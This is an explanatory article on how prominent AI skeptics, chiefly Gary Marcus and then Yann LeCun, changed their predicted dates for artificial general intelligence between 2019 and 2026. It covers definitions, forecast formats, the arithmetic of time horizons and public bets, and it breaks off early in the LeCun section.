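# How prominent AI skeptics changed their predicted dates for AGI, 2019 to 2026

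## What counts as a stated AGI date, and when has it changed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Computer scientists have been predicting when it will arrive for about sixty years. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would do any human work "within twenty years", and that year the statistician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology, lists both predictions. The dates changed a good deal in the 2020s. The best-known forecast of the early decade, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy, centred on the 2050s. By 2026 the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on that forecast from the blog Astral Codex Ten, and later dates came mostly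 from people who expect the present approach to AI to fail.

Four of those doubters have talked about dates often enough, and over enough years, to leave a usable record. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) cannot produce common sense by itself. Yann LeCun, who helped invent deep learning, disputes the narrower claim that large language models (LLMs), networks trained to predict text, will lead to human-level AI. François Chollet, a software engineer, designed a well-known puzzle test of machine reasoning. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, publishes dated predictions and grades them. Forecasters like Cotra had no quarrel with deep learning, but they belong beside these four because their models gave distant dates.

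The exact date of a statement can matter as much as the year, because a few major product releases divide the period. OpenAI released GPT-3, the first LLM to impress a wide audience of programmers and writers, in mid-2020. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months, so a remark from October 2022 and one from January 2023 were made before and after a major change. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first public reasoning model (an LLM trained to work through many steps before it answers), and in December it announced the stronger o3. By 2026 releases were too frequent for any one of them to serve as a landmark. On 5 February Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other, and OpenAI described its own as instrumental in creating itself.

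### One word, several targets

Mark Gubrud was probably the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 discussion of automated military production. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. No single threshold for AGI has become standard since then.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects the main definitions of AGI. Language models drafted most of this review for the research organisation RAND, and people checked it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some forecasters set a higher bar and require AI to equal the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Others focus on effects and reserve the term "transformative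 AI" for systems that change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides this standard into ten cognitive domains and scores machines on each, using tests adapted from ones made for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

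The choice of definition can move a date by decades, so an expert date is hard to interpret without its wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor." Some surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, while others define it as machines that beat people at every task.

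Speakers also differ over which event they are dating. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it visibly affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. But definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions.

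A vague threshold for AGI is easy to raise as machines approach it. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" scheme was one attempt to make this harder. It grades systems by performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and by breadth of abilities, with autonomy as a separate scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with making such shifts harder, because many levels leave no single threshold to move. It also criticizes the scheme for having no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the tests behind them, which leaves revision to the laboratory's discretion. Skeptics' dates mostly come from interviews and blog posts, where they may define AGI in one sentence or not at all.

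### What a date commits its speaker to

People put their expectations about AGI into at least seven forms. The wordings below are invented but typical.

| Form | Typical wording | Commits the speaker to | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | "My even-odds year is 2040" | Equal chances before and after 2040 | The spread: 1% or 20% by 2030 would both fit |
| Probability by a year | "A 10% chance by 2036" | One point on a curve | When the chance reaches half, if it ever does |
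| No-earlier-than date | "Not before 2035" | AGI is unlikely until 2035 | Every later year, and never |
| "Not in my lifetime" | The same words, from a speaker aged 60 | A no-earlier-than date some 25 years off | Everything after that; a speaker of 30 would mean a much later year |
| Horizon | "About ten years away" | A year that the listener finds by addition | Whether the speaker will use the same phrase next year |
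| Bet | "$1,000 at even odds that no system passes this test by the end of 2029" | Odds, a deadline and a test | AGI itself, if the test is narrower |
| Conditional date | "Ten years, if the new design works" | The wait once the condition holds | Whether the condition will ever hold |

Skeptics favour the no-earlier-than date, which is the kind listeners most often misread. A speaker who says "not in the next five years" might expect AGI in six years or in sixty. The speaker could switch from either expectation to the other between 2020 and 2024 and still use the same words.

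To compare several dozen public predictions, the research group AI Impacts recorded up to two years for each in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*: the latest year at which the speaker's words make AGI less likely than not, and the earliest at which they make it more likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives both years, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, had earlier reduced each statement in an older version of the collection to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. AI Impacts pointed out that this rule can place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though people who use the two phrases probably mean much the same thing.

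Some remarks give neither year. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) saw no obstacle in principle to thinking machines but did not expect them "anytime soon". Only their quick arrival could count against that prediction, and no date he gave later could count as a revision of it.

The usual mistake with numerical forecasts is to compare two different statistics. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. The year in the title was the mode, the single most likely year, but lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. When the group issued new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians and reported a large delay. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected them. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030, about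 two and a half years later than his earlier median. Comparing the new median with the year in the title makes the change look like three and a half years.

One forecast can also produce several headlines. In 2021, the rough odds that Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, gave for transformative AI were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. A reporter could truthfully write that Lifland saw a real chance of it within fifteen years, expected to wait four decades, or saw one chance in three that it would not arrive this century. A small probability for a near date is also a weak guide to the odds for later dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%. That is a firm disagreement with Anthropic about early 2027, but a reader who knew only the 6% could not tell whether its author's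 median was 2030 or 2060.

Bets are more exact because they need odds. Someone who bets $10 to win $1 that AGI will not arrive by a given date should think there is at least a 10 in 11 chance that it won't. But the two sides must agree on a test that a third person could judge, which usually makes the target narrower and easier than AGI. Sarma and colleagues suspect this is partly why prediction platforms give earlier dates than surveys do. Bets on distant questions also tie up money for years.

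A conditional date can count as a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala consider "if A, then B will happen" perfectly valid because it rules out some futures, but it can fail only if A happens. If a researcher says that human-level AI will take ten years once a new kind of network works, and the network never works, the prediction can't be proven wrong.

AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were on the order of a decade later. Its explanation is that people with surprising views or strong agendas volunteer them, while surveys also reach people who would have kept quiet. This selection pushes public dates earlier among enthusiasts. It might push them later among well-known skeptics, whose surprising view is that AGI is far off, though AI Impacts did not test the effect on skeptics.

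### A new date, or just a later year?

The basic sum is short:

arrival date = year of the statement + horizon

A speaker who says "at least ten years" in 2020 and "at least five" in 2025 has not changed their date, which is 2030 at the earliest both times. A speaker who says "about ten years" in both years has moved theirs from about 2030 to about 2035. Whether it is fair to call the second speaker evasive depends on the kind of forecast they were making.

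Suppose AGI has a constant 7% yearly rate of arrival, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decay. The probability that it has still not arrived after *t* years is e^(−0.07*t*). This falls to one half when *t* = ln 2 / 0.07, which is about 9.9 years, so that is the median wait. Now let a year go by without AGI. Nothing in the formula depends on how long people have already waited, so the calculation starts afresh and the median is again 9.9 years away. On this model "ten years away" in 2020, in 2025 and in 2030 expresses one unchanged belief. (If one counts whole calendar years, with a 7% chance in each, the probability of no AGI is 0.93^*n* and drops below half in the tenth year, so little depends on the choice.)

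Tom Davidson's 2021 report on AI timelines, which Epoch AI explains in a visual guide, treats every calendar year as a trial at building AGI with a constant but unknown chance of success. Because the chance is unknown, a forecaster's expected wait can grow as years pass without AGI. For example, a forecaster might give equal weight to a yearly chance of 12% and one of 2%, which makes the average chance 7% and the median wait 12 years. If AGI hasn't arrived after ten years, the forecaster should give the 2% rate about three quarters of the weight, because ten years without AGI were far more probable under that rate. The median wait is then about 21 more years, even though the forecaster has only applied the original beliefs consistently.

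Other forecasts drift more slowly. If someone in 2025 spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the years from 2025 to 2075, the median is 2050. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the same even spread covers 2030 to 2075, and its median is 2052.5. The date has moved later by half a year for each year that passed, and the horizon has shrunk from 25 years to 22.5. A person who started with this spread and still says 2050 in 2030 has therefore shortened the forecast by two and a half years, even though the stated date is the same.

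A forecast of AGI by a fixed year can also change while its stated probability stays the same. If the chance of AGI arriving is a constant 7% a year, the probability of AGI by 2040 is about 75% as seen from 2020, but about 50% as seen from 2030 if AGI has not yet arrived. A speaker who repeats "75% by 2040" in 2030 has therefore become much more bullish.

In all these cases, the passage of time alone either leaves the median date unchanged or makes it later. Between 2019 and 2026, it would push the median back by roughly three and a half years for an evenly spread forecast and seven years for a constant rate. A smaller delay may therefore reflect only the passage of time, while any move to an earlier date, even a slight one, must have another cause. These figures are approximate because few of the skeptics have described the curve behind their numbers. The skeptics also had new evidence to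 consider in those years, beyond the fact that AGI had not arrived.

### Always twenty years away

People have also long complained that AI forecasts keep repeating the same horizon, and skeptics have used this as a reason to distrust all of them. In the December 2014 EconTalk podcast interview *Gary Marcus on the Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Marcus cited work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. He said the central prediction was that AI was twenty years away, and that people had been saying so since 1955. He added the accompanying joke that predicting twenty years wins you a grant, predicting five would oblige you to deliver, and nobody wants to talk to you if you predict a hundred.

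His description matches the study by Armstrong and Sotala. Researchers had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of those 95 as expert, and 21 of the 62 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. They called the expert figure "weak evidence" that experts prefer that range. They considered an explanation close to Marcus's joke, that twenty years is near enough to make one's work matter but too far off for anyone to be proved wrong during a career. They found much the same pattern in the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and inferred that recent forecasts probably had the same faults.

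They also tested a second popular belief, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, and the predictions did not fit it. Only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the speaker's expected death, and AI Impacts later found practically no correlation between a predictor's age and the number of years until the predicted date.

Parts of the study have not held up. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread the column for how each prediction was reached, where "expert authority" was one possible entry. As a result, several people, including Rodney Brooks, counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. The finding that experts and amateurs predict alike therefore had no support. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, agreed and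 described himself as "naturally embarrassed". Armstrong counted the predictions again with better categories. Predictions of 10 to 25 years made up 54% of those from AGI researchers, 27% from other AI researchers, 47% from futurists and 36% overall. He thought the tendency remained in every group except the miscellaneous one, but he also called the data "incredibly sparse".

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes a different flaw in the argument from failed predictions. The predictions that have failed by any given year are disproportionately old ones and ones with short timelines. Someone who said "thirty years" in 1990, for example, could not yet have been wrong in 2012. If the failed predictions still resemble the whole collection, then recent predictions must differ from old ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.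 AI Impacts also compared predictions from before and after 2000 directly, which is a fairer test, and found that they look alike. It took this as some evidence that forecasters were not responding to what was happening around them, but not as strong evidence, because some reasonable forecasts, such as the constant 7% rate, look the same after time has passed.

The early evidence for "always" is mixed. All six of the collection's pre-1980 predictions put AGI less than thirty years away, but the median answer among the 63 respondents to an early survey by Donald Michie was fifty years.

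A stricter version of the idea, Platt's law (after Charles Platt), holds that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years from the day it is made. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI used it in 2021 against Cotra's report, whose median forecast was 2052, 32 years out. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the dispute that followed. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to the AI Impacts data and found that the law fit poorly. It fit tolerably, with a median wait of 25 years, after he dropped every prediction later than 2100, a step he called arbitrary. The blog concluded that forecast dates do seem to have moved forward by about a year per year if one compares 1960 with the present, but not obviously so after 1980.

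There is a mild tendency, in a small and untidy set of data, to predict AGI one to three decades away. In early 2022, on Mindscape's *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, Marcus still cited this pattern as a cautionary example, then allowed that AGI might really be twenty years away this time, or fifty. The tendency is even less useful for explaining later forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median AGI date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, which cut the horizon from about fifty years to seven. Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, but a habit of always saying "twenty years" would have left the horizon unchanged.

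### Four questions for any pair of statements

When a speaker's view shifts, it matters whether they acknowledge the change. Kokotajlo did so in a February 2025 note, which gave his median as 2028, up from the 2027 he had held since 2022, and named the argument that had persuaded him. In an unacknowledged shift, the speaker changes the date, the definition or the hedge but presents the new view as if they had always held it. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since interviewers seldom ask about old numbers, and a person with a wide range of dates in mind may mention the near end one day and the far end another. But acknowledged updates usually come with a reason, so readers can learn much more from them about how GPT-3 or ChatGPT affected someone's expectations.

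Two dated statements by the same person can be compared by asking:

1. Did the calendar date move, by more than the passing years would explain?
2. Did the definition move? "AGI by 2035" is a different claim if the term covered only desk work in the first statement and takes in household robots in the second.
3. Did the condition move? A speaker may drop an "if", or add one, and leave the number alone.
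4. Did the speaker say so?

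## How have Gary Marcus's dates changed?

Since at least 2013, Gary Marcus has estimated that AGI will probably arrive this century. He has also denied that it will arrive by various nearby years, usually in reply to someone who had just predicted that it would. He has offered to bet on several of these denials, which may be why they are better known than his estimate.

### The estimate: some time this century

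In the *New Yorker* article *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat to Humans?* (24 October 2013), Marcus thought it likely that machines would be smarter than people at "just about everything", beyond chess and trivia, before the end of the century. *Terminated*, a news item from January 2014, quotes the line. A year after the *New Yorker* article, in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet* (2014), he put the danger from superintelligent machines many decades away. He was vaguer in an interview excerpted on the blog Afflictor, where he said that true AI was a matter of "decades or centuries" and might come this century, but that Ray Kurzweil's forecast of about fifteen years was "not going to happen". Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has long predicted AGI by 2029, so the remark probably dates from about 2014.

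In the years around GPT-3, Marcus made arguments about AI's limits but gave hardly any dates for AGI. In 2019, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI*, which argued that AI lacked common sense and a deeper grasp of meaning. GPT-3 did not change his mind. In November 2021, in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, he compared the design behind GPT-3 to a very powerful streetlight, under which researchers were looking for keys that lay somewhere else. A few months later, he said on a podcast that AGI might be twenty years away, or fifty.

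Marcus defended the estimate at length about two months after ChatGPT's release, in a published exchange with Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow. (The transcript is undated, but it mentions news from January 2023.) They agreed that LLMs were nowhere near AGI and on most of what was missing, but disagreed about how long it would take. Booch expected a few generations, while Marcus thought AGI would "quite possibly" come before the end of the century and asked why the next 75 years should not be enough.

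His main argument was that a field can move quickly once it drops a wrong idea. Biologists had long supposed that genes were made of proteins. After Oswald Avery identified DNA as the material in 1944, they found its structure, deciphered its code and learned to copy it at will in just under forty years. Marcus thought AI was similarly stuck because money and talent were going to LLMs, but he doubted that the field would waste more than another five years before a substantial part of it looked elsewhere. He would still win if AGI needed seven more discoveries and researchers made one a decade.

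Booch replied that people had been wrong about this for as long as computing had existed. He thought the hard part was architecture, meaning how to combine reasoning, memory, planning and other abilities into one working mind, and he saw nothing that would compress that work into a few decades. Marcus acknowledged that integration was a "huge huge unsolved problem" and that nobody knows how many new ideas are missing or when they will come. His calculation about seven discoveries therefore shows little more than that AGI this century is possible.

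The broadcaster Andrew Keen gives the most complete version of the estimate in his notes to a later interview, where he writes that AGI will not come in 2027, perhaps not even by 2050, but will come by 2100. The notes are also undated, but Keen calls *Taming Silicon Valley* Marcus's "2024 book", which suggests that he wrote them in 2025 or later. Keen gives the years in his own words, and the only line about AGI that he quotes from Marcus is "of course we are getting to AGI eventually".

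Marcus gave a nearer figure at Bug Bash 2026, a software conference, where he listed the breakthroughs he thought AGI still needed: better ways of building models of the world, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to extract structured knowledge from raw data. According to the organiser's summary, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he believes these will take at least a decade. That puts AGI no earlier than 2036, which is compatible with "perhaps not by 2050". He set no upper limit, so the figure does not place him among the skeptics who, Toner (2025) argues in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, now expect human-level AI within twenty years. He also did not adopt AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that AGI is a "decade away", which he had cited in October 2025, in *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, as evidence that enthusiasts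 were becoming discouraged.

### The offer to Elon Musk

In late May 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied the next day, 31 May, with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000 against it. He defined AGI as any intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Because that is hard to judge, he added five things that he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

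1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what they want.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs, written in ordinary language, into a form that a computer can check.

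Musk would win if AI managed at least three. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other experts joined in. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that the pot stood at $500,000 by 3 June. They had still not heard from Musk.

Marcus's reasoning in the letter is more cautious than his bet. He argued that deep learning handles common situations well and rare ones badly, that perception is only one of the many parts of intelligence, and that engineers have no good method for building and debugging such complicated systems. He concluded that seven years "might well not be enough". He added that the field would have to invest in ideas beyond deep learning to reach AGI before the end of the decade. The bet was at even money, which makes sense for anyone who puts their chance of winning above one half, so it doesn't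 show how sure he was.

In June 2024 Marcus added a note to the letter, which he labelled a later clarification, requiring a single system to do all three tasks. This requirement is a natural reading of "general", but it also means he can no longer lose to three specialised programs that each pass one task.

### Shorter deadlines

In April 2024, Musk made a bolder guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that this wouldn't happen, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the bet to $10 million. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus rejected only the 2025 date. He put off responding to Musk's other guess, that the "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans in five years, because he did not know what "sentient compute" meant.

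Two months later, Marcus (2024) repeated that there would be no AGI by 2029, by the criteria he had already set out. He did so in a correction to his earlier claim that Kurzweil was moving his own forecast from 2029 to perhaps 2032, after Kurzweil wrote to deny it.

At the end of 2025 Marcus opened his list of predictions for the coming year with "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)", and remarked that few people would now disagree in public. Musk still did, writing on 31 August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In his reply, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) seriously doubted this and noted that neither of his two million-dollar offers had drawn a response. On 7 December the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı covered his talk at a technology fair in Dubai. In a report headlined with his forecast that AGI will not arrive in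 2027 (*NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*), the agency wrote that Marcus called this his number one prediction.

The table converts each statement to calendar years.

| Stated | What Marcus said, or what others reported | Arrival date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Machines likely to be smarter than people at nearly everything this century | Likely by 2100 |
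| About 2014 | Not in fifteen years; it might happen this century | After 2029, perhaps by 2100 |
| Early 2022 | Perhaps twenty years away, perhaps fifty | About 2042 or 2072 |
| May 2022 | No AGI by 2029 | 2030 or later |
| About January 2023 | Quite possibly this century; seven discoveries at one a decade would do | Possibly by 2100; the example ends in 2093 |
| April 2024 | Nothing smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | 2026 or later |
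| June 2024 | No AGI by 2029, repeated | 2030 or later |
| Probably 2025 or later | Not in 2027, perhaps not by 2050, but by 2100 | 2028 to 2100, perhaps the second half |
| End of 2025 | Not in 2026 or 2027 | 2028 or later |
| 2026 (Bug Bash) | The missing breakthroughs will take at least a decade | 2036 or later |
| September 2026 | Doubts superhuman AI for everything digital by the end of 2027 | 2028 or later |
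| December 2026 | No AGI in 2027 | 2028 or later |

Marcus's statements in the table don't contradict each other. For instance, if AGI arrived in 2060, that would fit all of them except his examples of 2042 and 2072, which he offered only as possibilities.

### Ten tasks at ten to one

On 30 December 2024, Marcus agreed to terms for a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. The bet is on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They took the tasks from two of Marcus's earlier essays and left out anything that needs a body, such as cooking.

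Ordinary adults could do four of the ten tasks: following a new film well enough to know when to laugh, answering questions about a new novel, writing a short biography or obituary without invented facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs with no made-up cases and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four would be difficult for even the most gifted people: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting arbitrary proofs into checkable form. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has built the product.

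If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. Let *p* be the chance that AI reaches eight. Brundage's side breaks even when

2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 10/11, or about 91%. So if Brundage took the terms at face value, he must have been at least 91% sure. But the same sum says almost nothing about Marcus. His side is worth taking for anyone who puts *p* below 91%, including someone who thinks Brundage will probably win. The two men added a note to make this point: the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

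Even the figure for Brundage needs some care. Both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result only determines who chooses the charity. A person who doesn't much mind which charity gets the money could accept poor odds to make a point in public. Brundage's odds were very poor according to the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, who gave him a 17% chance. At 17%, a fair stake against Marcus's $2,000 would have been about $410.

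Forecasters on the same site thought AI was much more likely to meet Marcus's older challenge, giving a 96% chance that it would achieve more than two of the five 2022 tasks before 2030. The two forecasts are consistent because the lists differ in difficulty. AI can achieve three of the original five tasks without cooking or making great art, but to achieve eight of the ten it must succeed at two or more of the four hardest.

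Neither wager has a winner as of early December 2026. Musk never accepted the 2022 proposal, whose date is still three years away, and the Brundage bet has about a year to run. At the end of 2025 Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the ten tasks, and maybe none had solved any. By September 2026 he put the number at "approximately zero". That is probably too low, given the proof task, which is on both lists. In November Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs, or translate them into checkable form, was changing mathematics. Marcus and Brundage had also made this task easier by limiting it to twenty papers that rely only on mathematics already in formal libraries, or within a short step of it, though the AI must get all twenty right. Even if AI completes that task, Brundage would need it to complete at least one of the book,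 screenplay and discovery tasks.

### What Marcus says he got right and wrong

Marcus grades his own predictions each year, and by his count, sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 came true. In his review of that year, he listed the absence of AGI alongside findings that GPT-5 was underwhelming and that AI agents had not become reliable. The absence of AGI is easy to check under most definitions, but the other two findings depend on who is grading. A prediction-market page, *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, calls his scoring of his 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable" and gives preference to general consensus. Marcus expected to do worse in 2026 because, he wrote, the field had become more open to new ideas, which made real progress more likely.

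Coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, were the first test of that. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the company OthersideAI, published a viral essay about models that build whole applications while the developer is away. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026), Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" and objected that Shumer gave no data showing that AI could write complex apps without errors. Two months later Marcus called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest single advance since the LLM.

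Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, since he also wrote that Claude Code was not "perfect, or even close". But he did not present the second as a concession. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to leaked source code with a 3,167-line component full of hand-written if-then rules. This made the product neurosymbolic, a hybrid of neural networks and the explicit rules of classical AI, which he had advocated for 25 years. In May, Marcus (2026) called its success "complete vindication" but added that it was "still not AGI".

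Whether Marcus deserves the credit depends on how much the rules contribute to the agent's performance. Programmers have always wrapped ordinary code around neural networks. If any such code counts as neurosymbolic, very few products are pure LLMs and the prediction was a safe one. The leaked code shows that Anthropic used rules, but not how much of the improvement came from them and how much from a better model. To find out, someone would have to test the agent with different models inside the same code.

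Marcus was more generous about AI's results in mathematics. When OpenAI released a large batch of new results from an unreleased model in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", but could equally be a clever use of proof-checking software with no value outside mathematics. He said OpenAI had disclosed too little about its methods and failure rate for anyone to tell which.

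The following month the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave two reasons why it was not AGI. First, Alpöge had guided the work for months, which a general intelligence would not have needed. Second, the proof relied on Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics. Medicine and business have no equivalent of either. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and noted that he had predicted in 2024 that AI would gain most where answers can be verified.

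The second reason, that most fields have nothing like Lean, is the stronger one. AI mathematics doesn't generally involve the heavy human guidance that the Riemann proof did. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI's model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. The comparison with Deep Blue understates how general Claude is, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude also writes software.

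### Consistent, or quietly changed?

Marcus has arguably been consistent. His denials all have deadlines, and he has been right about those that have passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that scores public predictions, marks Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 as missed, so Marcus's denial of it held. Marcus had also rejected 2029 before the offer to Musk, when he dismissed Kurzweil's date around 2014. The shrinking deadlines need not mean that his own expectations changed, because he was responding to dates that others had named, 2029 by Kurzweil and Musk, and 2025 and 2027 by Musk. Marcus accuses Musk of quietly pushing his dates back. Marcus's own denials could be said to move forward in the same way, although he extended one that had come true, while Musk replaced a forecast that had failed.

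However, being right about these deadlines proves little about the long-range estimate. In April 2024, a forecaster who gave AGI a constant 7% chance a year, which implies a median wait of about ten years, would have put about 89% on no AGI by the end of 2025. Someone at 1% a year, with a median wait of 69 years, would have said 98%. Both would have agreed with Marcus, so the result is only weak evidence for one forecast over the other. The 2029 deadline will be a better test.

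Short-term denials have replaced the long-range estimate in Marcus's yearly lists and his exchanges with Musk, but he did not drop the estimate. Keen's notes record him repeating it well after the first denials. The end of the range has stayed at 2100 since 2013, but his confidence in it has varied. His wording went from "likely" to "might" and then to "quite possibly", and Keen calls the most recent prediction confident.

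The near end of Marcus's range may have moved more. He spoke of many decades in 2014, twenty or fifty years in 2022, and at least ten years in 2026. If these remarks are taken at face value, the earliest date he considers possible has moved from the 2040s to 2036, though he has not described this as a change of mind. The evidence is thin, because the 2014 remark was about dangerous superintelligence, the 2022 remark was a passing "might be", and the 2026 figure comes from a conference organiser's summary.

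Marcus's bar for AGI has risen more clearly. In 2022, any three of five tasks would have been enough, and none of them required genius. His 2024 bet with Brundage requires eight of ten, and in September 2026 he listed Pulitzer-worthy novels, which most people can't write either, among the things machines still could not write. He and Brundage were open about where the harder tasks came from, and one of the two source essays was about matching leading humans. Still, a system that met the 2022 standard could fail the later one badly, and a reader who sees only "no AGI" in both years would not know that the standard had changed.

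In 2022 and 2023 Marcus held, as in his letter to Musk, that AGI would stay far off as long as the field bet everything on deep learning, and that progress could be fast once it stopped. By April 2026 he believed it had stopped. "The paradigm has changed", he wrote of Claude Code. This was well within the five years he had allowed in his exchange with Booch. By his own argument the change should have brought AGI closer, but he gave no earlier date. In the same article he described the hybrid design as only the first of four steps he had set out in 2020, and he gave no timetable for the other three beyond "in time".

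## How have Yann LeCun's dates changed?

In 2018, Yann LeCun thought AGI might take 50 years, or 100. By late 2024 he was saying that human-level AI, the term he now prefers, was quite possibly less than a decade away. He has hedged more since then, even though LLMs have improved a great deal, because he doesn't expect them to lead to human-level AI. In November 2025, after leading AI research at Meta for twelve years, he left to found a company that takes a different approach.

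### Fifty years, a hundred, or no date

In April 2017 LeCun believed researchers were "still decades away" from machines as intelligent as people, according to Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching*. He gave figures the following year in an interview with Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*. He said the main obstacle was getting machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do. He thought it would probably take ten years to find that breakthrough and put it to practical use, and this had to happen "way before" human-level AGI. He compared the breakthrough to a first mountain with an unknown number of others hidden behind it, so AGI "might take 50 years, it might take 100 years", though he had no doubt that it would come.

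This was a loose range, not a median. Ford also asked everyone for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, but only two people answered on the record, and LeCun was not one of them.

LeCun used the mountain comparison again in August 2019, in a conversation excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. This time he said there might be 50 mountains behind the first, and he gave no number of years. He thought the comparison explained why earlier researchers had been too optimistic, since they had seen only the first mountain. In the 1950s, for example, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program they called the General Problem Solver, then found that most interesting problems take exponentially more computing as they grow.

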